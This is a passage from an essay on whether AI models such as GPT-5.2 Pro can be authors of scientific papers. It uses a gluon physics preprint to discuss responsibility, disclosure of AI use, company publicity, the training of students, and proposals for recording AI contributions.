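Resnik and colleagues accept that future systems may become moral agents. They compare today's systems to an eight-year-old, who will probably be an adult in ten years but cannot vote now. They also don't think legal personhood would settle the question of authorship. American law has given corporations rights for more than 130 years but still does not recognise them as inventors.

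### Human authors can't always vouch for everything

Defenders of AI authorship can reply that people often fall short of this standard too. In a large collaboration, no one checks every part of the paper. Resnik and colleagues concede that we don't usually hold the head of a project fully responsible for misconduct by students or staff. If people may sign papers they can only partly vouch for, it seems inconsistent to exclude a model for the same failing.

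The gluon preprint is a poor example for this reply, because the physicists checked the formula and the proof by hand and so could vouch for the models' work.

We don't know whether each of the five did this. If Weil relied on the other four, he did what many human co-authors do. But he could have asked them to explain any step, and under arXiv's rule he shares responsibility for the whole paper.

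People sometimes sign a paper without checking it, but it does not follow that journals should accept an author who can't have a duty to check. A person who signs without checking has neglected that duty or relied on a colleague who accepted it, and others can ask that person for an explanation or impose a penalty.

Another commenter on Silicon Reckoner's post proposes, more modestly, that ACM let human authors list an AI as a co-author with no responsibility of its own, since ACM already makes every human author responsible for the entire paper. This would have done little harm in the gluon case, because five people would still have been responsible for equation 39 and no reader would have mistaken GPT-5.2 Pro for a sixth person. The benefit would also have been small, because the introduction already describes the model's contribution more fully than its name in the byline could.

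The harm would be greater in papers whose authors had checked less. Resnik and colleagues warn that people in complex organisations tend to pass responsibility to someone or something else, and that AI-assisted research carries the same risk. Naming a chatbot as a co-author would make it easier to pass on responsibility, because the chatbot can't object.

Physicists may also check less as the models improve. Guevara told Science, according to 科技导报's translation, that he expects AI to become so good at physics that people will rely on it daily without reviewing everything it does, as already happens in programming. If he is right, more physicists will put their names to proofs they have not followed, and it will be harder to dismiss comparisons between them and a model. That would be a reason to worry about what a human signature is worth, but the model would still have no way to answer for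 the proof.

Correctness is only part of what authors vouch for. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) is a paper that an AI system drafted about itself, under human direction over roughly 500 separate writing projects. Its human authors begin with an account of who did what. They cite Feng and colleagues, who argue that authors answer for the exposition and for giving proper credit as well as for the mathematics. The gluon physicists could check equation 39 with a recursion, but they needed to know the literature to credit Witten's 2004 remark.

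### When no person has done enough

The four physicists clearly did enough to be authors of the gluon preprint. Resnik and colleagues consider a harder case, in which a system does almost everything and people only read the paper and suggest small changes. If those people have done too little to be authors and the system is ineligible, the paper has no eligible author.

They propose involving people more from the start. If it is too late for that, a person could audit the analysis, reproduce some of the work or propose another interpretation. This makes sense for an experiment, where such checks are useful. It is less convincing for a theorem that a model has proved from one prompt and a computer has verified, since the extra work might serve mainly to justify naming a human as an author.

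OpenAI tried another approach in October 2026. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, it called three new sets of AI-generated manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to act as shepherds by organising groups to understand the results. Raw data doesn't need an author, though someone must answer for where it came from. The people who turn it into a paper that others can learn from could earn authorship in the usual way.

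### Whose interest would the byline serve?

Naming GPT-5.2 Pro as an author would also have advertised it. OpenAI put the product's name in the headline of its announcement, but physicists rarely cite press releases, whereas every citation of the paper that listed the authors would have repeated the name. The preprint lists its authors alphabetically, so GPT-5.2 Pro would have come first, just ahead of Guevara, and shortened citations would have read "GPT-5.2 Pro et al."

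Two of the five people who would have decided whether to name the model as an author worked for the company that sells it. They might still have decided well, and the preprint is much more restrained than the publicity. The mathematician Fournier-Facio saw a similar contrast after OpenAI announced a result in group theory that summer. He told Scientific American he thought the company's mathematicians had done their best to credit earlier work in their paper, but that there was also a "big PR machine" aimed at sounding as impressive as possible. Naming a model in the byline would bring some of that publicity into the paper itself.

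Leaving people out can also serve a company's interests, because a proof with no human author makes the model look more independent, whether or not that was OpenAI's reason for withholding the names. Rivalry can also affect who is named, as Tristan Buckmaster alleged in the dispute over fluid flow. According to Axios, he also raised concerns about whether private material from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had played a role in the company's solution.

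A further problem is that other physicists could not try the internal model. They could check its proof, but they had to take OpenAI's word for how the model produced it. Listing the model as an author would have promoted an ability that outsiders could not test.

### Does a company's name help?

Unlike a model, a company can keep records, reply to complaints and pay compensation for mistakes. OpenAI told Scientific American that it took responsibility for the group theory result and would update the paper, and in October it promptly withdrew three faulty manuscripts. A company also remains responsible when an employee leaves, as Weil has since done.

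But a company's name doesn't identify anyone who understands the argument. According to Computational Complexity, if OpenAI published its paper on the Erdős unit distance problem, it should list everyone who worked on the model and provide at least a corresponding author. ACM does not allow collective authorship, so, as Silicon Reckoner points out, OpenAI would have to name people to publish its computer science results in an ACM journal.

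OpenAI's name on the gluon preprint causes little confusion about the physics, since four physicists also signed. It is less clear who should answer questions only OpenAI can settle, such as what the internal model was and what instructions it received. Naming the person at OpenAI responsible for the records would have been more useful than Weil's unexplained signature.

Computational Complexity also suggests that a model becomes a tool once the public can use it, so its makers no longer need to be listed as authors when others use it in their work. By that standard, OpenAI could not claim authorship of the gluon preprint because of GPT-5.2 Pro's conjecture. Its claim would have to be based on the unreleased model that wrote the proof. Lupsasca would belong in the byline either way, as one of the physicists.

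### Bern's and El-Khadra's worries

Zvi Bern and Aida El-Khadra, the two particle theorists who commented on the preprint for Science, both expect AI assistants to help with routine tasks, catch errors, speed up writing and connect distant fields. But they also raised concerns about researchers using AI without saying so and about the loss of work that has traditionally trained graduate students, and a rule about bylines would hardly address either.

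Earp and colleagues explain why undeclared use is hard to prevent. Before language models, a person who wanted credit for a paper they had not written usually needed someone else to write it. That person might object, but a model will not. The gluon authors disclosed their use of AI, and they had good reason to, since OpenAI wanted people to know. A physicist who fears that colleagues will think less of the work has a reason to hide it. Allowing AI authors would not change that, because someone who hides a model's help would also leave the model out of the byline.

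The gluon formula illustrates the training problem because it came from the sort of manipulation that, as Krys noted, takes up much of a PhD. Students learn from failed attempts as well as the successful one. Guevara had that training before he calculated the six-gluon case by hand. A student who gives the expression to a model gets the formula without the practice, and may later be less able to tell when a model is wrong.

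How a paper credits the model doesn't change the effect on students, which depends on whether supervisors still give them problems that a model could solve faster. Resnik and colleagues ask scientists to consider the effect on the workforce before they pay a company for an AI system instead of hiring a person. They don't say how a supervisor should weigh that effect against a quicker result.

### Between a byline and silence

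Several proposals would give models more credit than the gluon preprint does without making them authors. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) proposes standard categories for AI contributions, such as suggesting a hypothesis, analysing data or helping with the writing. GPT-5.2 Pro's conjecture would count as suggesting a hypothesis, but none of the examples clearly covers a proof, so theorists would need a category for that.

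Under the same proposal, papers would state which person verified each AI contribution. This would improve the gluon preprint, which doesn't say who checked what. If it said, for instance, that Skinner checked the first step of the proof and Guevara the recursion, readers would know whom to ask about each.

To make undeclared AI use less common, Earp and colleagues would require a declaration with every manuscript. Authors would choose one of three options: no generative AI, copy-editing only, or substantive use, which they would then describe. Earp and colleagues compare this to declarations of financial interests, which can't stop people from lying but do make disclosure normal and dishonesty easier to punish. The gluon authors would choose the third option. They would still need to write a good description, because readers would learn even less from a ticked box than from their one sentence.

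Some scholars would go further and require authors to submit all their prompts and the model's replies. Earp and colleagues oppose this for ordinary help with writing. Dishonest authors could edit the record or hide their AI use, and others might avoid asking a model half-formed questions if strangers would later read them. Reviewers, already in short supply, would have to read the files. Journals also don't ask human collaborators for their emails and early drafts.

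They make an exception when readers need the exchanges to judge the results. By that standard, the gluon authors would not have to release their chats, because a physicist can check equation 39 and its proof without knowing how anyone thought of them. But the preprint also makes a claim about what two AI models did, which readers can't check from the mathematics. The transcripts are the main evidence for that claim, and a company is using the paper to demonstrate its product. There is a good case for releasing the transcripts, even if most authors should be free to keep theirs private.

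*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends that researchers keep more than the successful chat, including the prompts, the model version, the alternatives they rejected and the changes people made. The detail of the record should be in proportion to how much the machine contributed. The rejected alternatives matter because authors can choose which conversation to publish. The graviton transcript, for example, came from a chat that had branched off from earlier ones. For ten mathematical results in summer 2026, OpenAI released a model's narration of its thinking with each solution. A narration may be easier to follow than a transcript, but it is the model's account of the work and does not show what people asked it to do.

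Resnik and colleagues suggest giving each AI research system a tracking number, much as a laboratory uses serial numbers for its microscopes. If one system proved prone to a certain kind of error, others could find the papers that had relied on it. One difficulty they note is that models change with updates and fine-tuning, so someone would have to decide when a system has become a new one. The gluon preprint already has this problem. It and OpenAI's announcement describe the internal model differently, so a physicist who wanted to look up that model's other work would not know what to search for.
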